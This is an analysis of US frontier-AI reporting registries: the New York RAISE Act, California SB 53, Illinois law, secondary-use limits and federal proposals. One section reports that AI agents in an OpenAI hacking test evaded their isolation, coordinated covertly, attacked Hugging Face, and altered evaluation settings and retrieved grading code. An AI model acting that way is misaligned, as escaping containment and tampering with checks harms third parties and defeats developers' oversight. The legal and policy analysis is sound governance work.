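# Mandatory reporting registries for frontier AI and limits on secondary use

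## Registries, reporting and secondary use

A registry is a central record, kept by or for a public body, to which named parties must report. American pharmacists report to one kind of registry when they dispense controlled drugs, and banks report suspicious transactions to another. Mandatory reporting means that the law specifies what to report and sets a penalty for failing to report it. Governments have begun to use registries for artificial intelligence. The reporting duties in US laws concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These duties fall most heavily on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained such a model and have revenue above a threshold, set at $500 million a year in the state laws.

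Developers already publish much about their models, mostly in model cards, which describe a model's tests and known limits. But each developer decides what goes into its cards, and different companies' cards can be hard to compare. A registry office can ask every developer the same questions at set times. It can also ask for information that no company would publish, such as how it protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The office then has a standing, comparable record that competitors, journalists and most of the rest of government can't see. *AI Model Registries* (2024), which proposes fuller registries, argues that the registration rules then taking shape in the US, the EU and China left governments knowing too little about the capabilities, architecture, computing power and security of frontier models.

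The more complete a registry is, the more uses other people will find for it. Much of the debate about registries is over who else may read them and for what purposes.

### What an AI registry could hold

An AI registry could hold five kinds of information, and they differ a lot in whom they describe:

1. The developer's identity: its legal name, its owners, someone to call. New York's law on frontier models sets up a registry of large frontier developers that starts from this.
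2. The model and its deployment, meaning how the developer makes it available to others. An entry might give the release date, the computing power that went into training, and what the model can do. It might also cover internal use, where the developer's own staff run a model that nobody outside can get.
3. Incidents. US frontier AI laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, among them certain thefts of a model and losses of control over one.
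4. The customers who have access: the drug company or university that rents the model, and perhaps what it wants the model for.
5. Individual users' activity: what somebody typed, or the fact that the developer's filters flagged an account.

When a developer reports its own identity and models, it is both the reporter and the subject of the report. It chose the business, has lawyers, and knows what is in the file because it wrote it. In a prescription database, a state's record of dispensed controlled drugs, the pharmacist is the reporter and the patient is the subject. Entries about a developer's customers and users would follow the same pattern. If a biologist's questions set off a filter, the developer would be required to file the report, but the biologist has not agreed to it, has no obvious way to correct a mistake in it, and may never learn that it exists.

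Incident reports can contain information about both developers and individuals. A report that somebody copied a model's weights is about the developer's security, but it will probably also describe a suspect, who may be an employee. A report of misuse will describe a user. So a registry meant only for incidents can end up holding files on individuals even if no legislator decided that it should.

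*Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) describes a similar case, in which the entry of companies like Uber and Airbnb into regulated markets led private companies to send government more data on individuals than ever, in the name of regulatory oversight. The data covered customers as well as the companies being regulated.

### Where a limit can go

The law can restrict a registry's list of a developer's customers at four points: collection, access, use and onward transfer. A collection limit could require developers to report only the number of customers they have in each country. An access limit could let a detective see customers' names only with a warrant. A use limit binds people who have lawful access, so an official who checks the list for companies under sanctions, for example, could not then offer it as evidence in a tax case. A limit on onward transfer would stop the registry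 from passing a copy to another body, or would allow it only if the recipient accepts the same rules.

Limits on collection, access, use and transfer cannot replace one another. If a registry limits access but not use, a detective with a warrant can use the names for any purpose. If it limits use but not transfer, the limit may no longer apply once a copy reaches an agency with its own rules. Limits on collection are the strongest, because nobody can obtain from the registry names it never collected, but the developer still has those names and investigators can seek them there.

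Legislators can also exempt a registry from public-records law, which is easily mistaken for making it confidential. Every US state has a statute, like the federal Freedom of Information Act, that lets the public request government records, subject to a list of exemptions. An exemption allows the office to refuse a journalist or a competitor who asks for the customer list, but the developer still has to send the names in. It doesn't stop a detective from reading them, because the detective isn't making a public-records request. It also doesn't limit what the detective does next or stop the office from sending a copy to the tax authority.

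Exempting an AI registry from public disclosure may even make misuse worse, because it would also keep out the outsiders most likely to notice an official misusing the registry. *Coopting Privacy* (Koningisor, 2025) argues that American police benefit from both privacy statutes, which let them gather information that others can't get, and transparency laws, which let them keep that information from the public. Its opening case is Daniel Prude, who died after police in Rochester, New York, restrained him in March 2020. When Prude's family asked for the body-camera video, city officials first required them to sign a medical-privacy release, and later admitted knowing that the law did not require one.

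The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main statute governing how federal agencies share records about people. It lets an agency disclose a record without the person's consent for a "routine use", which is a use the agency has announced in advance and considers compatible with the purpose of collection. *Gutting the Privacy Act* (2021) describes this exception as a loophole. The Act protects only individuals and binds only federal agencies, so it does not protect a developer's own filing with a state office.

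Federal policy has also pushed toward sharing since March 2025. *Executive Order 14243* (2025) requires agency heads to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access" to unclassified agency records to find waste, fraud and abuse, and to rescind or modify guidance that hinders sharing them. Agency heads must also try to get "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal funding, including data in third-party databases. These requirements apply only as far as existing law allows, so a limit on sharing registry data survives the order if Congress wrote it into a statute, but probably not if it exists only in an agency's guidance.

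### Secondary use and function creep

Secondary use means using registry records for a purpose other than the one the office collected them for. It can happen once, with a single file. Function creep is the gradual spread of a system to purposes it was not set up for.

Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found hundreds of publications a year that used the term "function creep" but none that analyzed it. The paper proposes defining it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The proper activity is what the system is for, so adding developers to a registry is not function creep. A transformative change is a change of kind, and it is imperceptible if each step looks like a small extension of the last. For example, an office might share incident reports with cybersecurity officials, then with the police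 in cases of theft, then with the police whenever they ask. The change is contestable because someone should have had to argue for it and nobody did.

Under this definition, if a legislature votes openly to give police access to a registry, that is a secondary use but hardly function creep, even if it feels like it to the person on record. The term is also pejorative, as Koops notes. Calling a new use function creep is a way to demand a debate about it, but doesn't show that the use is bad.

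An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that function creep should not be treated as an exception, because the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. On this view, repurposing is normal and people should expect it. A registry is much simpler than the systems the essay discusses, but the assumption still seems sound for whoever drafts the law, since someone will eventually want to use the records for a second purpose if they can serve one. Limits on secondary use are easier to write before that happens.

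### The case for reuse and the case against

The simplest argument for reusing records is that a second agency that collects the same facts spends public money and makes the reporter fill in another form. Agencies that never compare records can also miss problems that the combined records would reveal, such as a payment to someone who isn't entitled to it. This is the official case for the 2025 order, though the order includes no estimate of how much money is at stake.

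Reuse also solves crimes. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police learned little from witnesses and surveillance footage except that he had seemed to be talking on a cell phone. Google's Location History service then logged a phone's position about every two minutes for the user's own benefit. With a warrant, officers had Google produce anonymized records for every phone within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery, narrowed the list in stages, and ended with three names. One of them, Okello Chatrie, pleaded guilty. The case is a strong example, but because the police had a warrant, it supports reuse with an access limit better than reuse without one. The AI equivalent would be an incident report that leads investigators to whoever stole a model. A rule forbidding the registry office to share that report with them would be hard to defend.

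The first objection to reuse is that it can break assurances people were given about who would see their information. Immigrants without legal status file US tax returns, and the tax agency long encouraged them to, on the understanding that returns are confidential. *Data invisibility in United States national healthcare datasets* (2026) reports that the agency formalized an information-sharing agreement with immigration enforcement in April 2025. The Trump administration has also given immigration authorities data on non-citizens in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, according to *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans' lung health* (2026).

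People who expect their records to be used for other purposes avoid the programs that collect them. In one survey, 9.6 percent of adults in immigrant families with children said that they or a relative had avoided Medicaid or its counterpart for children because they feared risking a future green card. *The role of nonfinancial factors in the Congressional Budget Office's health insurance coverage projections* (2026) cites the figure, and the budget office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, has built this effect into some of its Medicaid estimates. The survey concerned a rule that counted use of benefits against applicants for permanent residence, so it measures fear of the state more than fear of a database.

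There is better evidence on reporting to the police. Under a federal program called Secure Communities, local police helped to detect unauthorized immigrants among the people they arrested. Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst (2024), in *Community Engagement and Public Safety*, studied its county-by-county introduction using a national survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they reported them. Once the program was in force, Hispanics were 30 percent less likely to report a crime, according to NBER's summary of the work, *Increased Immigration Enforcement and the Public Safety of Hispanics*. Offending against Hispanics rose, but the number of reported crimes did not change, so police statistics alone would not have revealed either effect. The later version, *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (2026), explains that the two effects offset each other.

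An AI registry office could make the same mistake, since the number of incident reports can stay steady while incidents increase and developers become less candid. The comparison with crime reports is loose because developers, unlike crime victims, face a penalty for not reporting. But developers still choose how hard to look for incidents and how much to write down.

### Warrants, subpoenas and the third-party doctrine

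The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant. To get one, they must persuade a neutral magistrate that they have probable cause, meaning a "fair probability" that the place they want to search holds evidence of a crime, and they must describe what they are looking for with some particularity.

An administrative subpoena is a demand for records that an agency issues without a judge's prior approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations* (2012) counted over 300 instances in which federal agencies had this power in some form, and *No Warrant, No Problem* (Ayoub and James, 2026) describes numerous agencies that can now use it to obtain sensitive data. If the recipient refuses, the agency usually has to ask a court to enforce the demand. The judge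 asks whether the investigation has a legitimate purpose, whether the records may be relevant to it, whether the agency already has them, and whether it followed its own procedures. The agency does not have to show probable cause. Only some of the statutes restrict what happens to the records afterwards. The health-care fraud statute limits further dissemination, but the controlled-drugs statute, which federal agents have used to obtain records from prescription databases, does not.

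The person a record describes has very little say over its disclosure. In a case under the health-care statute, the court held that someone whose records an agency subpoenas from a third party has no standing to ask for the subpoena to be quashed, so only the holder of the records can object. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used administrative subpoenas to ask technology companies about users who criticize its operations. Google and Meta have begun to resist, partly out of worry about future congressional investigations, the Hindustan Times reported in *Tech Giants Ramp Up Resistance to ICE* in October 2026. A registry office that received such a demand would be in Google's position, but might be less willing to oppose another part of government.

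The warrant requirement has a large gap. Under the third-party doctrine, a person who voluntarily gives information to somebody else generally loses constitutional protection for it. The doctrine goes back to *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips held by the bank, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which it held the same for the numbers a telephone subscriber dials.

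The Court has since narrowed the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for the location records that wireless carriers keep. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it held 6–3 that police conducted a search when they got Chatrie's location data from Google, even though the data covered only about two hours and he had turned the location service on. The majority set the doctrine aside because location records are far more revealing than bank slips, and because people do not really "share" information just by using their phones in the ordinary way. The Court left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was sufficient.

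*Miller* and *Smith* still stand, but it is unclear how far the new reasoning extends. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that it casts serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information, and gives Google search terms as an unsettled case. What people type into an AI model seems similar. The majority compared Location History to emails and documents, which a user reasonably regards as private even on a company's servers, and a long exchange with a chatbot seems closer to those than to a canceled check. But this is a guess, since no court has ruled on it, and it concerns only police who go to the company. Whether police may read an exchange that a law has already sent to a government registry is a different question.

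Legislatures can protect personal records more strongly than the Constitution does, but they have often done so only partially. In *The Politics of Privacy in the Criminal Justice System*, Murphy (2013) counted over twenty federal statutes, with no common template, that restrict who may obtain or release particular records, from health histories to video rentals. Murphy found that the provisions on police access tend to require a subpoena rather than a warrant, though they regulate use as well as acquisition. Koningisor points out that every one of these statutes has an exception for law enforcement.

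## State reporting laws: New York, California and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report to a public office. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came first and has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026 and will phase in the duties over 2027 and 2028. New York's act is the best one to study as a registry because it requires registration, incident reports and quarterly filings, and the state has already opened the portal that will receive them.

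New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which she signed into law on March 27, 2026. The changes gave New York the same computing and revenue thresholds as California, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

### Registering in New York

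The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the registry. It is a small new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* reported that the state has budgeted $10.4 million for staff and computer systems to carry out the act. DIGIT's portal opened on November 10, and large frontier developers have until January 1 to register. The Paypers named OpenAI and Anthropic among these developers and reported that the state may take action against companies that don't register, though a spokesperson would not explain how.

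A large frontier developer registers by filing a disclosure statement, and without a current one it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the statement to give the developer's identity and every name it does business under, its main address and New York offices, and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held developer must also name everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more, or held one in the previous five years. If the parent company is publicly traded, the developer only has to name holders of 50 percent or more, and most listed companies have no such holder. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

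Even New York's most basic entry, the disclosure statement, includes information about people who did not file it. An investor who sold a 6 percent stake in a private AI company in 2023 will be on record with the state in 2027 and has no say in it. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The act keeps contact details off that list but has no similar rule for owners. The public-records exemption for incident reports does not cover disclosure statements, though some of the ownership data may still qualify for a general exemption in New York's public-records law.

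The department divides the cost of running the registry among registered developers. A developer that fails to file, or files false information and doesn't correct it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for even the smallest company that has to register. The ban on operating is a much bigger threat. If a large frontier developer fails to transmit a required document, the attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

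The statement must contain whatever information DIGIT requires, so the office can add questions to the form. The act also lets it consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. These powers are useful because the technology changes every few months, but they also let the registry start collecting new kinds of records, perhaps including customers' names, without a vote in the legislature.

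### What developers must report

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* requires all frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, to report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't wait for its own investigation to finish. When an incident puts people in imminent danger of being killed or badly hurt, the developer has only 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police. That warning does not have to go to DIGIT, so DIGIT may learn of the most urgent incidents after other agencies do.

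The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also report incidents. DIGIT must review the developers' reports and may review the public's.

The definitions are in the full text of the law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. An event counts as a critical safety incident if it is one of the following:

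- unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

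A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

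If someone copies a frontier model's weights but nobody has been hurt yet, the developer does not have to tell DIGIT. A government would most want to know at that point, before the thief has used the model, but investigators relying on the registry might not learn of the theft until it has injured someone.

The act also lets the attorney general seek penalties only from large frontier developers. A startup that has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year has the same duty to report incidents as OpenAI, but the act sets no fine if it fails to do so, so reporting is not fully mandatory for it.

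Every three months, large frontier developers must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summary is due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter under the department's guidance, according to the National Law Review's guide to the act, although a developer can agree on a different schedule with the office. These summaries may prove to be the most valuable records in the registry, because companies often run their strongest models internally well before releasing them. However, a developer only has to summarize the assessments it has made. It must publish a framework explaining how it assesses risk from internal use, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't follow that framework. How much a company has to report therefore depends largely on how many assessments it commits to in its framework and how thorough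 they are.

### Who may read the reports and what they may do with them

The act requires DIGIT to take "all reasonable precautions" to restrict reports related to internal use to "personnel authorized to know the information". This limit does not cover incident reports about models that the public uses, though it probably covers those that involve internal use. DIGIT itself seems to decide whom to authorize.

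The access limit also matters less because DIGIT may, at its discretion, send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities." The act gives examples of factors to weigh, including the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate with other agencies, but DIGIT isn't limited to them. The act doesn't define "governmental entities" or limit the term to New York, so it seems to cover a city police department, the FBI and another state's regulator. DIGIT may consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security before it sends something, but it doesn't have to.

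DIGIT must consider one recipient, the attorney general, who can sue developers under the act. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, a week after the portal opened. If a developer reports an incident and mentions that its staff had turned off a monitoring system it had promised in its framework to keep running, it has given the state evidence for a penalty.

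Article 44-B of the General Business Law, which contains the whole act, does not limit what recipients do with a report. They don't have to use it only for safety purposes, delete it after a time, or notify the developer or anyone named in it. The National Law Review's guide describes the department's guidance on registration, filing dates and amended reports, and mentions no conditions on recipients. Recipients can offer a report as evidence against the developer, whereas federal law restricts some uses of the cyber incident reports that companies file. The article also preserves all rights and remedies under other laws, and its bar on private lawsuits applies only to suits over violations of the act itself. The legislature's findings state that the purpose of incident reporting is to inform public authorities promptly of risks to public safety. A court might consider that purpose if a provision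 were ambiguous, but it gives nobody a right to object if, for example, the tax department asks for a copy.

The act exempts incident reports from New York's Freedom of Information Law, even after DIGIT passes them to another governmental entity. But New York can exempt them only from its own law. Once a report reaches a federal agency or another state, that jurisdiction's public-records law applies, including any exemptions for trade secrets and investigations. The New York exemption also seems to contain a drafting error. It covers internal-use assessments under section 1421, but developers send their summaries under section 1422. A court would very likely apply the exemption to the summaries anyway.

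DIGIT could fix much of this itself because the act authorizes it to adopt rules. It could adopt a rule to send reports only to agencies that first agree in writing on how they will use them. This would limit how agencies use the reports, although a later head of the department could repeal the rule.

### How California and Illinois differ

California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York's reporting section is plainly modeled on that of SB 53, which CounselStack reproduces, and long passages are identical. California's confidentiality rules are stricter where the two laws differ. The state must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to internal-use reports to staff with a "specific need to know". Officials may send a report only to the legislature, the governor, the federal government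 or appropriate state agencies, and must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and security more broadly.

That list is still broad. "The federal government" includes every federal agency, and the 2025 executive order on data sharing directs agency heads to give designated officials access to their unclassified records. California may also share reports that developers' employees make under the state's whistleblower rules. The reporting section doesn't require officials to remove the employee's name first, though the whistleblower rules may protect it.

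In Illinois, developers must report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to the National Law Review's summary of the act. Enforcement lawyers will therefore see every report, whereas New York's office has to consider whether they should. Registration starts in January 2027, with ownership data and a $1,000 daily penalty much like New York's. Incident reporting and annual independent audits start in January 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Neither of the other states requires such audits, and Illinois developers must publish a redacted version of each one. Neither summary describes a public-records exemption for incident reports or a power to share them, but Illinois may have adopted both provisions, since it borrowed heavily from the other two laws.

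| | New York | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting starts | January 1, 2027 | January 2026 | January 1, 2028 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident, once the developer determines or reasonably believes that one happened | Critical safety incident, once the developer discovers it | Critical safety incident, once the developer has facts to reasonably believe that one happened |
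| Deadline | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk |
| Recipient | DIGIT | Office of Emergency Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Secrecy | Exempt from public-records law; access limit for internal-use reports only | Exempt from public-records law; stricter access limit, also for internal-use reports only | None described by the National Law Review for incident reports; redacted audits are public |
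| Onward transfer | Any governmental entity, at DIGIT's discretion; DIGIT must consider the attorney general | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Attorney general receives reports directly; no other transfer described |
| Limit on recipients' use | None | None in the reporting section | None described |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, favors starting with compulsory disclosure because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. People disagree more about having three versions of the disclosure requirement. Carnegie Endowment (2026) praised New York for harmonizing with California instead of adding to a patchwork. A month earlier, the Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) had objected that a law almost the same as California's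 still means duplicate filings and slightly different requirements for the same risks.

A developer with an incident in the spring of 2028 would have to notify three states, but the extra work looks minor because it could send each of them nearly the same few paragraphs. The larger problem is that a different office would hold each copy under its own rules about who may receive it, so the report and anyone it describes would get only as much protection as the least protective state gives.

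New York and California both let their offices accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of their own, if the federal standard is at least as strict. New York would still require the developer to send it a copy of each federal report, but California's section has no such requirement. So if Congress creates a national registry (the FRONTIER bill is one proposal), California could stop receiving new reports while New York continued to receive them.

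### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well a large group of AI agents could hack. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block high-risk cyber activity. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how they found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

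Only California's reporting duty was in force at the time. But the three states define a critical safety incident in much the same way, and according to LexBlog, New York's duty to report such incidents follows California's, so the same analysis applies to all three.

Deception is the only part of the definition that might fit. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the categories for stolen weights and loss of control. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, but the category for harm from a catastrophic risk requires more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage.

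The agents got around their isolation, which was one of OpenAI's controls. It is arguable whether they used deception or just found a hole. According to an OpenAI statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Those actions are closer to subverting the developer's controls, though still not obviously deceptive.

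The definition excludes behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. OpenAI designed this evaluation to elicit hacking, not to find out whether the agents would escape and attack a real company, so the natural reading is that the exclusion does not apply. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that it does apply, because the company had removed the safeguards and asked for cyberattacks, and the agents carried them out.

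The behavior must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The case for reporting seems strong on this point, since hundreds of agents broke out of a closed test and attacked an outside target on their own. The definition of catastrophic risk describes this kind of conduct on a larger scale.

OpenAI probably had to report to California within 15 days. The same facts would probably require a report within 72 hours in New York starting in January 2027, and in Illinois starting in 2028. Uncertainty about whether the law required a report is uncomfortable for one of the most serious AI incidents so far. The developer is the first to judge whether an event must be reported, and it has reasons to decide against reporting. The public reporting channel helps a little, because Hugging Face could have used it to report the break-in without waiting for OpenAI.

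On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state could lawfully have used an incident report in that case. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services send reports to appropriate state agencies, and its reporting section doesn't stop those agencies from using a report against the company that filed it. But the state could also have built its case without one, because OpenAI had published its own account of the incident and METR had published an investigation. Any report OpenAI filed would be exempt from public-records requests. The suit is therefore poor evidence about how states use developers' reports.

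### Sharing reports between states

Narayan proposes that New York share developers' confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use, and argues that this would need no new legislation. The reason for sharing is that the most consequential risks may appear during internal use, before a model is released to the public, when only the company and the state it reports to know about them. States without a frontier AI law, currently most states, receive no reports.

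New York's act seems to allow DIGIT to send reports to another state's regulator, because it may send them to any governmental entity. California's list is less clear, since "appropriate state agencies" probably means California's own. It also helps that DIGIT sits inside a financial regulator, as the department should already know how the platform works.

A secure platform would protect the reports from hackers, but it wouldn't control what happens after an official in another state downloads one. The report would then be subject to that state's public-records law and to any power its attorney general has to demand records from state agencies. If forty states joined, developers would have to worry about how forty more offices handled their reports. The plan would be much safer if DIGIT required each state to sign an agreement on use, retention and further transfer before giving it access.

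### What the public gets to see

Critics also complain that the public will learn too little. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that New Yorkers can report an incident to the state but can't read the reports that companies file. From 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. WRFA's article calls it a public report, but the act doesn't require DIGIT to publish it.

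The secrecy may also affect researchers. The state has launched an AI research center at Binghamton University to test advanced systems independently, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. DIGIT might be able to narrow that gap by sending the center some of the internal-use summaries, if a state university's research center counts as a governmental entity. Few people would object to that secondary use.

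The usual argument for secrecy, that developers will write fuller reports if the public can't read them, supports withholding technical details, and withholding everything for a few months. It does little to justify keeping the whole report from the public permanently. A useful account of how agents escaped a test has to describe the weakness they exploited, and publishing that could help the next attacker. A developer with 72 hours to report will also get some facts wrong, and it will report less if the press covers each early guess.

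A developer deciding how much to write in a report probably worries less about journalists than about the attorney general, who can seek penalties, and about plaintiffs. New York's exemption from public disclosure doesn't keep the report from the attorney general, and it probably doesn't stop a plaintiff suing under another law from asking a court to order the developer to produce its own copy. Legislators who wanted candor would have done better to limit how officials can use a report against the company that filed it. Under the exemption, the public gives up access and gets only a weak assurance that the reports will be frank.

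Only California has any experience so far, and its reports have been confidential since the law took effect. Yet in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and twelve colleagues (2026) still write that the state needs to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. This is slight evidence, but it suggests that confidentiality alone hasn't ensured this.

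California's Office of Emergency Services is due to submit its first annual report to the legislature on January 1, 2027, according to the state's schedule, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Like New York's, the report will contain only anonymized and aggregated information. Only a handful of companies have to report, so there may be little to aggregate. If the office reviewed two incidents that year and one was the break-in at Hugging Face, any description detailed enough to be useful would also identify OpenAI.

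## A national registry for the United States

The United States has no national registry of frontier models. Researchers proposed one in 2023, the Biden administration tried to require regular reports in 2024, and a bill now in the House would set up a registry in the Commerce Department. Federal officials have gained early access to the strongest models through voluntary arrangements whose terms they won't publish.

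### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

A few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. They wanted a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security to register models at or slightly above GPT-4's level. Developers would confidentially tell the office each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

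Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who was also advising OpenAI, then helped to write a fuller version. In *AI Model Registries*, Elliot McKernon, Hadfield and two co-authors asked for a minimal registry with no licensing and no mandatory safety standards. Developers would register a model before deploying it and check the entry twice a year. Each entry would cover:

- the developer, and whether the model is open-source;
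- the model's size, its general architecture and the computing power used to train it;
- the amount, type and origin of the training data, and the hardware;
- the security measures that protect the model;
- the methods and results of any tests the developer has run;
- what the model does, and how the developer monitors it after release.

Developers already have nearly all of this information on file. The proposal also limits collection to what the office can clearly link to the registry's goals. The list has no field for customers or users.

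Both proposals would keep the entries confidential. Under the 2024 version, anyone could look up whether a developer had registered a model, but only approved officials could read the rest. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets. It would also hide the locations of data centers and the names of people with access to a model, which could help a thief or saboteur.

Neither proposal limits what officials may do with an entry once they have read it. Hadfield and colleagues expected the registry to help enforce export controls and the ban on biological weapons, and thought that companies that evaded registration might deserve attention from law enforcement. These uses aren't secondary, because the proposal includes them from the start. But if a registry's purpose includes enforcing existing laws in general, very few government uses will count as secondary.

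Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed who should receive which information. Only government would learn how developers train their models, what they are training now and where they deploy them. Government, other developers and independent experts would all receive risk assessments, accounts of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. Developers could also send evidence of a dangerous capability to some agencies and not others, for example to a biosecurity agency but not the trade regulator.

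This scheme sorts information mainly by commercial sensitivity, so it protects developers better than users. In the paper's biosecurity example, records of who or what has used a model's risky biological capabilities, and of violations of the developer's usage policies, are in the category shared with government, competitors and outside experts. The paper suggests removing the developer's name from some reports to protect its reputation. It doesn't suggest removing users' names, although developers could presumably report policy violations as totals.

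### The 2023 executive order and the 2024 rule

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that today's laws adopted. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

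In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*, a rule to make the reports quarterly. It would have covered companies that were training such a model or planned to within six months, and companies with very large computing clusters. But the scheme rested on the president's order, which a later president could revoke. President Trump did so in January 2025, before Commerce had made the rule final, and the quarterly requirement never took effect.

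### What the FRONTIER bill would collect

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is the most detailed attempt to put a registry into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the registry.

The registration rules in section 4(k) closely follow New York's wording, so a large frontier developer would file the same names, addresses, owners and contacts as in New York. It would renew the statement every year instead of every two years and pay a fee. The penalty for operating without a current statement would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details.

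This registry would list companies, whereas Hadfield's would list models. Commerce would still receive details of the models, because the bill requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model, including its risk assessments. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Over time, Commerce would collect much of the confidential information that the earlier proposals called for. The reports would be hard to compare, though, unless the Under Secretary prescribed a common format.

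The bill also defines a large frontier developer differently than the states do. A company qualifies if it has trained a frontier model and, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. This definition would cover a well-funded lab with few customers, which the states' revenue test misses. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the registry to smaller companies.

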